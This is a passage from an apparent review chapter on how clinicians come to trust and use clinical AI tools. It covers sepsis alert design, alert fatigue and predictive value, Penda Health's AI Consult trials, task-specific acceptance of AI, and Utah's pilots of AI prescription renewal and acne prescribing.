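Five main features of the user environment affect how staff experience a clinical AI tool: when the output arrives, where it appears, how many extra steps it takes, how often it interrupts, and whether staff can check it immediately. Time pressure makes all five matter more. Opening a second program might take ten seconds, which matters little on a quiet morning but is a good reason to skip the tool when six patients are waiting.

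### The same tool on two wards

As the earlier sepsis example showed, the same tool can be right far more often on one ward than on another, because the condition is more common there. A formula makes the link exact. Suppose a tool with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp monitors N patients, and the prevalence of the condition is p. The numbers of alerts are then:

correct alerts = N × p × Se

false alerts = N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

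Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

PPV = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

The table applies this to a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on two wards of 1,000 patients each.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 2% |
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
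| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 240 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |

A patient with the condition is eight times as likely to set off an alert as a patient without it (80% against 10%), so an alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by eight on either ward. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 on ward A, but only from 1:49 to about 1:6 on ward B.

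Nurses on ward A therefore have good reason to trust the same alert that nurses on ward B have good reason to doubt. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff on ward A spend 7.5 minutes checking alerts for each real case they find, while staff on ward B spend 36 minutes.

Making the tool more sensitive would hardly help ward B. Even if it caught all 20 cases, only 20 of 118 alerts (17%) would be correct. To match ward A, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.2%, which would cut false alerts from 98 to 8. A hospital can also set a stricter alert threshold, but the tool then misses more cases. If a stricter threshold lowered sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 98%, ward B would get about 32 alerts, 12 of them correct, and the tool would miss 8 patients instead of 4.

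Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to all alerts, including correct ones, after many false or unhelpful ones. Repeated alerts make it worse. Suppose the software on ward B shows each of 98 false alerts three times, but each of 16 correct alerts only once, because staff start treatment. Then only 16 of 310 pop-ups (5%) are correct, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of most alert systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to handle them.

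### A sepsis alert that waited for visible signs

Henry and colleagues studied a system that did much better, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from patterns in five years of records from three hospitals. Between October 2018 and April 2019, they interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months.

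TREWS replaced a rule-based alert that appeared whenever a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS and remembered the old alert as often wrong and very repetitive. One physician called it irritating because it "kept telling you to reorder lactate" (a blood test) each time someone opened the chart, even if the doctor had already recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital had no records of the old alerts, so the researchers could not compare the two systems directly. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by similar criteria had sepsis.

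After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the TREWS developers held each sepsis alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction that staff could verify, rather than sending it as early as possible. A physician could then examine the patient and respond on the TREWS page by confirming sepsis, dismissing the alert or pausing it until more information came in. Henry and colleagues think holding alerts back probably contributed to trust, because doctors may reject a prediction that arrives before they can see anything wrong.

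A larger study of five hospitals, including the one where the interviews took place, measured how clinicians used TREWS. Over two years, the system screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The system's sensitivity was 82%, and 38% of the evaluated alerts turned out to be sepsis.

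Staff thus kept responding even though only about 38% of the system's alerts were correct. This was probably because checking an alert was quick and could settle whether it was right, and because 38% was still about twice the rate for the old kind of alert. But an entered evaluation shows only that somebody responded, whether they dismissed the alert in two seconds or examined the patient first. The 38% may also not be an independent test of accuracy, since the design of the page suggests that it rests on evaluations by clinicians who had just seen the alert.

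The interviews may also give too favourable a picture. All the participants worked at one hospital and had agreed to talk about the system. The team that installed it had attended staff meetings and adjusted it when staff asked. The authors' affiliations include Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI, and two authors, Henry and Saria, had helped to develop an earlier version of the risk score.

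An early-warning system that waits for visible signs gives less advance warning. Staff at another hospital had the opposite problem with Sepsis Watch, which predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, quote a nurse whose job was to alert emergency doctors to the tool's warnings. The nurse said the doctors did not want to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, whereas "we're trying to catch it before it's unstable". The clinicians who used TREWS said they might act before symptoms appeared if trials supported doing so, or if they saw patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

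### A sepsis score that doctors ignored

In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Parsons and colleagues, an emergency physician said of another sepsis alert in the United States that "most of us ignore it" because it had not helped them decide what to do next. Clinicians in the study also found alerts disruptive and said that important data could arrive late or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues then designed a replacement. It predicts how the risk of sepsis will change over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce that uncertainty. The six clinicians in the study thought it far more useful than the old score. But it was still a prototype when Parsons and colleagues published their review in 2025, so nobody knew whether doctors would use it on a busy shift.

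Parsons and colleagues explain such failures through task-technology fit, a concept that Goodhue and Thompson introduced in 1995. Fit is how well a technology helps people with their tasks, and it depends on the task, the person and the technology together. For example, clinicians found percentages useful for deciding which patient to see first but confusing when they had a single patient in front of them, perhaps because it is unclear what to do differently at 34% than at 29%. In Austria, the team behind a tool for predicting delirium replaced its percentages with three risk categories soon after its introduction.

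The review covers 21 qualitative studies of tools that work from tabular data, such as vital signs and test results. In six of them, clinicians did not have time to use all of a tool's features. In two, entering the data a tool needed did not fit how clinicians worked during patient care. These counts are only a rough guide, because the studies addressed different questions and only eight involved a tool in actual use. The review includes the TREWS interviews, so it does not independently confirm them.

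For *Provider Perspectives on Sociotechnical Alignment of Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Behrens, Noteboom and Brooks (2026) interviewed 11 clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They found that the clinicians used a decision support system selectively because it produced too many alerts and fit poorly with their work. Pharmacy staff write that system's recommendations from clinical guidelines, so it differs from tools that learn from past cases.

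### Trusting a tool that is hard to use

Staff can find a tool's output fairly trustworthy and still dislike using it. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at a hospital in Haifa, Israel, of a language-model system that drafts reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. A physician revised the AI's draft for 100 patients, and a physician wrote the report alone for another 100.

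At the end, the physicians rated their trust in the AI's findings and suggestions at an average of 3.7 out of 5, but they rated the tool only 2.0 for efficiency, 1.7 for ease of use and 1.7 for reducing their workload. They blamed an uncomfortable interface and the lack of a connection to their usual reporting software. They also had to cut the AI's drafts from an average of 205 words to 93, while reports written without AI averaged 77. In revising the drafts, they reduced the average number of recommendations per report from 3.5 to 0.5.

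Only three physicians took part, so the averages are weak evidence about physicians in general. They still show why a hospital should ask about trust and ease of use separately. Gorenshtein and colleagues name low trust in AI outputs as a consistent barrier, but their own survey gives clearer evidence of a problem with the interface. Giving these physicians more evidence of the tool's accuracy would not address their main complaint.

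### Warnings that staff can take in at a glance

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) takes much less effort to use. It predicts which hospital patients are likely to deteriorate and shows a green, yellow or red circle in the patient list that staff already use. Clicking the circle opens a page showing what contributed to the prediction and how it has changed during the patient's stay.

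Schwartz (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians at two US hospitals who had used CONCERN for between one and six months. They judged it mainly against their own impression of the patient. Their trust grew when the colour it showed matched that impression and fell when it did not. One nurse said she would trust it less if it showed a green circle for a patient she was worried about.

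Some clinicians did not mind disagreeing with the colour, because they treated it as one piece of information among many. One physician found that a yellow circle had appeared only because staff were documenting a great deal for other reasons, but still appreciated the prompt to look at what was going on. Like the TREWS users, these clinicians could tolerate errors because a wrong colour caused them little trouble. Schwartz suggests that staff may demand closer agreement from a tool that tells them what to do or that they cannot work without.

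Many clinicians also expected to rely on such tools more at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. They also have less time then to check whether a tool is right. CONCERN can also work less well when staff are busy, because it uses nursing records, and nurses dealing with an emergency write their notes later.

Because CONCERN uses nursing records, a nurse's agreement with it is a weaker test of its accuracy than it seems. Its developers built it on evidence that nurses document more often, or in different words, when they are worried about a patient. If a worried nurse sees a red circle, it may simply reflect her own worry. The same circle could give useful new information to a doctor who has not yet spoken to her.

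Some nurses said they had changed their documentation, or would change it, so that CONCERN's colour would match their view of the patient. Doing so could make the two match more often without making the tool better at predicting deterioration. It would also add to nurses' work, although the developers designed CONCERN to avoid extra documentation.

The study is limited because the participants knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have softened their criticism, and because none of them worked in intensive care. The hospitals also introduced the tool during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little opportunity for in-person training. Some users understood the tool poorly, and a few were frustrated that nobody had taught them about it.

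### From a button to automatic alerts in Kenya

Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, has tried both a tool that clinicians must open and one that interrupts them. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, gave 85 of the AI's responses one of the top two marks on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe, but clinicians often did not act on correct advice.

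A tool that runs only on request also cannot catch mistakes that nobody suspects. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her and said she would have missed the defect "on any other day". The case illustrates the purpose of automatic checks, but one success does not establish how often they catch something a clinician would have missed.

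Penda introduced the redesigned version in January 2025. It runs in the background and sends the record to the language model GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

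Penda put much of its work into timing. At first, it considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking them back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert set off a new check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which could cause a series of unwarranted pop-ups. Clinicians also paused in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished.

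Penda also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs did, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how the clinics recorded histories, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Even medically correct alerts can add to alert fatigue if staff have no practical way to act on them.

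Korom and colleagues studied the rollout of AI Consult in 15 clinics, where 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording alerts without showing them, so the researchers could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved.

In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little better than those who could not. Penda staff visited the clinics and found that the system responded slowly because many clinicians were using it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the advice came too late to help.

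Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, adjusted the alerts, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among the others. Because the changes came so close together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better timing and how much from coaching and peer pressure. The clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study.

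Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had used AI then rated the records of 5,666 visits from the whole study. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to rule out chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

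In a survey, all respondents with access to the tool said it had improved the quality of their care. Only 63% of those invited answered, and clinicians who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply.

### What a randomised trial found in 2026

Better records do not always mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the redesigned AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

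Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

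The tool improved the notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. It also did not lengthen the median consultation, which was 11 minutes in both groups.

A panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response to the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

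This looks like under-reliance, even though the tool appeared automatically and needed no separate program, so inconvenience alone can't explain why staff ignore good advice. Some clinicians may have trusted their own judgement more, and some advice may still have come too late or been hard to carry out. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier rollout had included coaching and comparisons with colleagues. The panel also had the advantage of reviewing the cases afterwards, without a queue of patients.

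Two of the authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda Health. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues report that the company had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

### Whether good fit makes trust justified

A tool that fits well into the workflow can help staff form justified trust when the fit makes checking easier. A doctor who gets an alert at the bedside can examine the patient and learn something about the tool, but learns little if the alert comes after the patient has left. Reducing false alerts also gives staff time to check the remaining alerts.

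Better fit can make a tool more popular without making it more accurate. Parsons and colleagues cite a survey of 247 clinicians in which better fit increased their intention to use decision support, partly because it made the software seem less risky, though convenience may not make the software any safer. In their theory, Goodhue and Thompson treat better performance, not greater use, as the final goal, and they warn that pushing people to use a technology more can make their work worse.

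In the Haifa trial, the three physicians gave the AI 4.0 out of 5 for improving the quality of their reports. But reviewers who did not know whether AI had been used gave the reports produced with and without it the same average quality score, 0.94 out of 1.

At Penda, Korom and colleagues could compare the tool's final colour for each part of a visit with the independent physicians' ratings. The table shows how often those physicians found an error.

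| Part of the visit | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The alert colours help indicate errors in diagnosis and treatment, so a clinician has reason to look again after a red alert about either. For tests, the error rate was about the same whatever the colour. A clinician with calibrated trust would therefore take a red alert about treatment more seriously than one about tests, but the screen shows both in the same red. The exact error rates are uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

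The physicians found errors in about a third of the treatment plans that ended with a green tick. A busy clinician could easily read the tick as approval of the plan, although Penda added it only so that people would stop waiting for an alert.

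## Why staff accept AI for some tasks and not others

A nurse may be glad to let software draft her handover notes but object if the same software decides which patients need isolation. Staff often trust a tool for one task but not another, a pattern known as application specificity. Four properties of a task help explain whether staff accept AI for it: how serious an error would be, how easily the user can check the output, how much the tool decides on its own, and how close the task is to what the profession regards as its own skill.

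The risk from an AI tool depends on how serious its mistakes are, how easily staff can catch them and whether it acts without asking. Suppose a note-writing tool makes a mistake in 20 of every 100 notes, and the doctor, who was in the room, catches 95% of them. One mistake per 100 notes gets through. Now suppose a tool that advises on isolating infectious patients is wrong in only 2 of 100 cases, but the nurse has no quick way to check it and catches half of its mistakes. One mistake per 100 cases still gets through, and it may do far more harm because an infection can spread across the ward. If the hospital let the isolation tool act without asking the nurse, both of its mistakes would get through.

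Staff may resist even a safe tool because they see the task as central to their job, or because they fear losing a skill they no longer practise. That fear has a practical basis, because a nurse who has stopped assessing patients herself will be worse at noticing when the software is wrong.

The table applies the four properties to some tasks that clinical AI now performs. The entries are rough judgements and might differ between hospitals.

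| Task | Possible harm from an error | How the user can check | What the tool decides | Closeness to professional skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a visit note | A wrong drug or symptom enters the record | Compare it with the visit | Wording and what to leave out | Low |
| Answering a dosing question | The patient gets the wrong dose | Look it up elsewhere | The content of the answer | Medium |
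| Marking a possible polyp | The doctor misses a growth or takes a needless biopsy | Look at the marked spot | Where to draw attention | High |
| Guiding a biopsy needle | The needle injures tissue or misses its target | Watch the scan as the needle moves | Part of the needle's path | High |
| Prescribing an acne cream | The patient gets the wrong treatment | Review the case, before or after | The treatment, within a short list | High |

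### One specialty and three roles for AI

In *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice*, Goh, Chia and colleagues (2024) asked one group of specialists about three uses of AI. Comparing different groups, such as radiologists and nurses, would reveal little about the effect of the task because the groups differ in so many other ways. All three uses concerned polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for them with a camera, in an examination called a colonoscopy.

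The 165 respondents were gastroenterologists and surgeons from the Asia-Pacific region, about half of them in mainland China or Taiwan. They answered an online questionnaire between late 2022 and January 2023. Their average age was 44, two thirds were consultants or senior consultants, and 67% had used AI at work.

The questionnaire asked respondents to imagine an informal meeting with three colleagues. In the detection scenario, the first colleague described an algorithm that had flagged a polyp during a colonoscopy. The colleague had taken an extra biopsy, and the algorithm was right. In the characterisation scenario, the second said that the algorithm could also tell adenomas, which may become cancerous, from harmless hyperplastic polyps. In the intervention scenario, the third said that an algorithm could use ultrasound to guide a biopsy needle more precisely than a human.

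For each scenario, respondents rated risk, acceptance and trust from 1 to 7. The risk item was "I expect major risks involved with the artificial intelligence diagnosis." The acceptance item was about whether the algorithm could, in some cases, do the task better than people. The trust item was "I am ready to try the method myself."

| | Detection | Characterisation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
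| Median risk rating | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Median acceptance rating | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Share who accepted the use | 83% | 79% | 72% |
| Median trust rating | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Share who trusted the use | 85% | 85% | 72% |

Trust was clearly lower for intervention than for detection or characterisation, which did not clearly differ from each other. If there were no real difference, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a million. Acceptance was also lower for intervention, though the evidence for a difference from characterisation was much weaker (p = 0.02, in a study that made many comparisons). The gap in trust amounts to 22 people out of 165. Nearly three quarters of the specialists were still ready to try the guided needle, and few refused any of the three uses.

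Goh and colleagues expected perceived risk to rise as the AI became more involved in the procedure, but it stayed the same. The wording of the item may explain this, because it asked about "diagnosis" even when the AI was guiding a needle. If the ratings are accurate, respondents were less willing to use AI for intervention even though they didn't think it more dangerous, so the other properties must explain their reluctance. A doctor can look at a marked polyp before doing anything, and a laboratory can examine a polyp after the algorithm has classified it, but a needle is already in the patient while the AI guides it. Steering a needle is also a manual skill that specialists spend years learning.

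The survey cannot separate these explanations, because ease of checking, autonomy and closeness to professional skill all changed together between scenarios. The evidence given to respondents also changed, as the first colleague described a confirmed success while the third only made a bold claim. The paper also describes the intervention scenario as AI-guided removal of polyps, but respondents read about a biopsy needle, so the 72% may not apply to removal.

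The trust item measured readiness to try a method, which is closer to accepting the method than to being willing to depend on it. For example, a doctor could be ready to try a guided needle once, with a colleague watching, without trusting it much.

The 93 respondents with more than ten years in the specialty expected less risk in all three scenarios than the 69 with ten years or less, but the two groups did not differ in acceptance or trust. Goh and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors are more confident that they can handle problems.

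### What American doctors use AI for

General surveys of AI use can hide differences between tasks. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. It found that over 80% use AI professionally, about twice the share in 2023. The average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3 over the same period.

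The exact figure, 81%, includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% reported at least one use from a list of 17. The most common were these:

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
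| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this work is writing and summarising. Only 17% of physicians used AI to help with diagnosis, so the 81% figure is very weak evidence about whether doctors trust it to diagnose. Even the 17% figure reflects use rather than trust, since a physician who glances at an AI's list of possible diagnoses after making up their own mind would count as a user.

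Low use doesn't prove distrust either, because many physicians have no diagnostic tool available or work in a field where none would help much. Among physicians who considered diagnostic help relevant to their practice, 45% already used it or expected to within the year. Respondents expected AI to bring the greatest benefit in diagnostic ability and efficiency. But 88% said that validation of a tool's safety and efficacy was important to adopting it, and the same share were at least mildly concerned about losing skills. This concern was stronger among physicians in their first ten years of practice, who have had less time to acquire those skills.

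The publisher Elsevier asked about trustworthiness more directly in a survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries and regions. According to *专业临床AI工具加速普及，下一道门槛是什么* (金, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 49% used AI at work, but only 37% considered current AI tools trustworthy. At least 12% therefore used AI without considering the tools trustworthy, and the true share is probably higher, since some of the 37% may not have used AI.

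### Note-writing tools

Doctors readily accept note-writing tools because drafts are easy to check, nothing enters the record without the doctor's approval, and few doctors want to do the typing themselves. A wrong allergy or dose in a note can still cause harm, but the doctor has a chance to correct it before anybody acts on it.

Staff can accept AI note-writing tools even when the notes are flawed. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), a clinician complained that one tool recorded physical examinations poorly, particularly of muscles and joints. It also confused the speakers, entering something the doctor had said in the history as the patient's own report of a swollen hand. The medical reference service epocrates lists background noise and interruptions among the causes of errors and advises careful review.

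That review takes time. In a survey that Medical Economics (2026) presented at a webinar, 42% of respondents said AI saved them no time, although the benefit that most often excited them was spending less time on documentation. The figure is rough because people who attend a webinar on AI are hardly typical, and one of the two presenters worked for Heidi Health, which makes a note-writing tool. Still, it suggests a limit to the appeal of tasks whose output is easy to check. Reading every draft closely may use up the time the tool saves, but doctors who stop doing so lose the safeguard that made the task safe to delegate.

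Staff can also accept an AI's writing but reject its advice within a single document. In the Haifa trial described earlier, the three physicians cut the AI's drafts by about half but removed most of its recommendations. The cuts may only reflect a preference for short reports, but they are also consistent with doctors objecting less when software describes findings than when it decides what should happen next.

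The division between AI that writes notes and AI that gives clinical advice is becoming harder to maintain. According to the Miami Herald, the note-writing company Abridge is adding decision support to its product, as part of a wider move from documentation to advice on diagnosis and treatment. A doctor who has found a tool's notes accurate for a year still doesn't know whether its treatment advice is any good, but the familiar screen makes that easy to forget.

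### Language-model advisers and older decision support

Older clinical decision support systems perform tasks that their users didn't choose. A sepsis alert, for example, appears whether or not the nurse asked for it. Staff who use a language model for advice choose what to ask, so they can limit it to questions whose answers are easy to check.

Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 US clinicians each work through two complex cases based on real hospital records. One case involved a lung transplant patient with pneumonia, failing kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy. Several antibiotics were possible, but each had drawbacks. The clinicians could use a language model and thought aloud as they worked.

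Participants used the model to look up facts such as doses and contraindications in 86% of the observed encounters. They gave it plenty of detail about the patient in 82% of encounters, but in 70% they only scanned the answer for a number, a drug name or a sign that their plan was acceptable. One hospital doctor compared the model to UpToDate, a reference database that clinicians have long used, "but faster". Another participant said, "I don't want it driving the reasoning unless I ask for it." The percentages are based on at most 24 encounters (12 participants with two cases each), but the behaviour was consistent.

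Several participants deliberately used the model only as a reference work, although they believed it was capable of deeper analysis. They kept the choice of treatment, which they saw as their own job, for themselves, so their acceptance depended on more than the model's competence.

Doctors who ask AI only for doses may miss out on its help with weighing treatments. Rahdari and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (unrelated to the colonoscopy survey) of 92 physicians making decisions about managing patients. Physicians who had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored higher than those without it, though they spent longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. But an earlier trial by the same group found no significant improvement in clinical reasoning when doctors had access to a language model. In the Kenyan trial, AI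 Consult improved treatment plans but didn't clearly improve patients' outcomes. The evidence that AI advice makes doctors better is therefore mixed.

The way a tool presents a task can change whether staff accept AI for it. Rahdari and colleagues had five of their 12 participants first write a note to a specialist, summarising the case and asking a question, and then give that note to the model. These clinicians examined the advice more closely than the other seven did. They checked whether the model had identified the main problem, and one objected that it should have recommended giving the patient oxygen first. Doctors routinely write to specialists, so the note may have made the exchange feel like consulting a colleague. However, the two groups were different people with different instructions, so this is only a promising observation.

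A much larger set of usage data shows that doctors ask AI for more than facts for a note. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises research published in October 2026 on OpenEvidence, a language-model service that answers clinical questions. The research covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and users submitted 270 million queries in total. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mainly about treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

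A query about treatment can still be a simple lookup, so these figures are consistent with the smaller study. They also show that clinicians are willing to consult AI about central parts of their work as long as they ask the question and make the decision. None of the older decision support systems described so far spread as quickly. Convenience must be part of the reason, because clinicians did not have to wait for a hospital to install anything or put up with alerts they had not requested.

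The clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, which makes sense because they know least about those fields and have the most to gain. They are also least able to notice a plausible mistake there. A cardiologist can check an answer about a heart drug against years of practice, but can check one about a skin disease only by opening the tool's references. The number of queries doesn't measure how often clinicians opened the references.

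### Nurses who want a version for their own unit

Many staff think a tool should be specific to their kind of work. For *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 nurses from seven hospitals in Shanghai and Jiangsu province between January and March 2026. Seven worked in intensive care, and the rest in departments including surgery, psychiatry and paediatrics. All had some knowledge or experience of language models.

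An operating-room nurse demanded a version built for her department, telling developers, "Do not try to fool us with a general version." A nurse who trains staff in newborn intensive care said that staff cannot simply apply knowledge from adult units to newborns, and that specialists in newborn care should review the material the tool draws on. The errors these nurses feared help explain the demand. In newborn intensive care, nurses measure many drugs in micrograms per kilogram, so a misplaced decimal point could be disastrous. A psychiatric nurse worried that a provocative phrase might set off self-harm or aggression. Nurses also feared wrong advice on isolation and disinfection in infectious diseases, and long answers in the emergency department when staff had only seconds.

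The errors that count as serious differ from unit to unit, and nurses can judge a tool only against those in their own unit. The nurses also wanted to be able to check a tool's advice, and said they would trust it more if it showed which guideline, textbook or hospital protocol the advice came from. Protocols are usually specific to a unit.

The nurses accepted AI for records, teaching materials and looking things up, but not for clinical judgement, emergencies or emotionally difficult conversations. One intensive care nurse would have banned it from any stage involving patient safety or medication monitoring. Another said, "It is an assistant, not the boss." Their reasons concerned both safety and professional identity. They mentioned errors and blame, and they did not believe software could replace a nurse's ability to notice small changes in a patient or to give comfort by holding a patient's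 hand.

In practice, the nurses were less strict about AI than their statements suggested. Every product they named was a general-purpose chatbot, and 16 of the 17 used Doubao, a popular Chinese one. Ten listed support for clinical tasks among their uses, though this might only mean drafting records. One of the ten was the nurse who favoured the sweeping ban. Another nurse in the same kind of unit found chatbots useful for summarising the key points about complex, critically ill patients, which is uncomfortably close to assessing them.

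General-purpose models appeal to staff because they cost little to try, run on any phone, and can help with patient leaflets, training quizzes and research summaries without anyone buying new software. Patients' needs also cross departments. A woman on a surgical ward may also have diabetes, depression and a newborn baby, and a tool confined to surgery would be of limited help with her. Among clinicians in the Elsevier survey who used AI for work, 56% often or always used general tools, against 34% for tools made for clinical use. Use of the clinical tools was up from 22% in 2025, however, and clinicians rated them higher for usefulness, reliability, authority and safety.

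AI tools made for medicine do not necessarily give better answers than general models. Spichak, writing for the medical publisher JMIR, describes a disputed study in which general models beat OpenEvidence on benchmark tests. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate's own AI. The general models may have been trained on some of the exam questions, and OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, had created one of the tests. Exam questions also differ from the ones doctors ask at work. To address this, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence.

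None of these comparisons tested the nurses' claim. An operating-room nurse needs to know whether a model gets her department's procedures right, rather than which model answers the most medical questions. A hospital could find out by giving a general model its own protocols and testing it on questions from each unit, with that unit's nurses marking the answers. The tool's sources and test results would then be specific to the nurses' work, as they ask, whichever model it used. This would offer them more than a separate product called "operating-room edition" that had never been tested in an operating room.

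The interviews are a limited guide to what nurses in general want. Li and colleagues recruited through professional and personal contacts, some participants knew the researchers, and the study excluded nurses who had avoided language models altogether. Those nurses might have been less interested in a better version of the technology.

### Prescribing in Utah

When a tool only advises, the clinician still makes the decision. In 2026 the US state of Utah began letting software make some decisions itself, which revealed a disagreement about what kind of task prescribing is.

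The first pilot, in January, allowed a system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as routine and "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". Doctors on the state's licensing board disagreed. They wrote in a letter to the department that every refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", to adjust doses and look for side effects and drug interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that 11 of the 14 board members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot while medical professionals reviewed it.

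Professional pride alone does not explain the board's objection. Some renewals are routine, but others are for patients whose kidneys have been getting worse unnoticed for a year. Members had also learned of the agreement only after the service was running, and being left out of a decision about their own field is unlikely to have made them more willing to accept it.

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further with a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. This time, the state involved members of the licensing board in developing the plan, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software may treat only mild to moderate acne in adults, and only with drugs applied to the skin. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and anyone who needs other medication goes to a human clinician.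 ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out how physicians' review loosens:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
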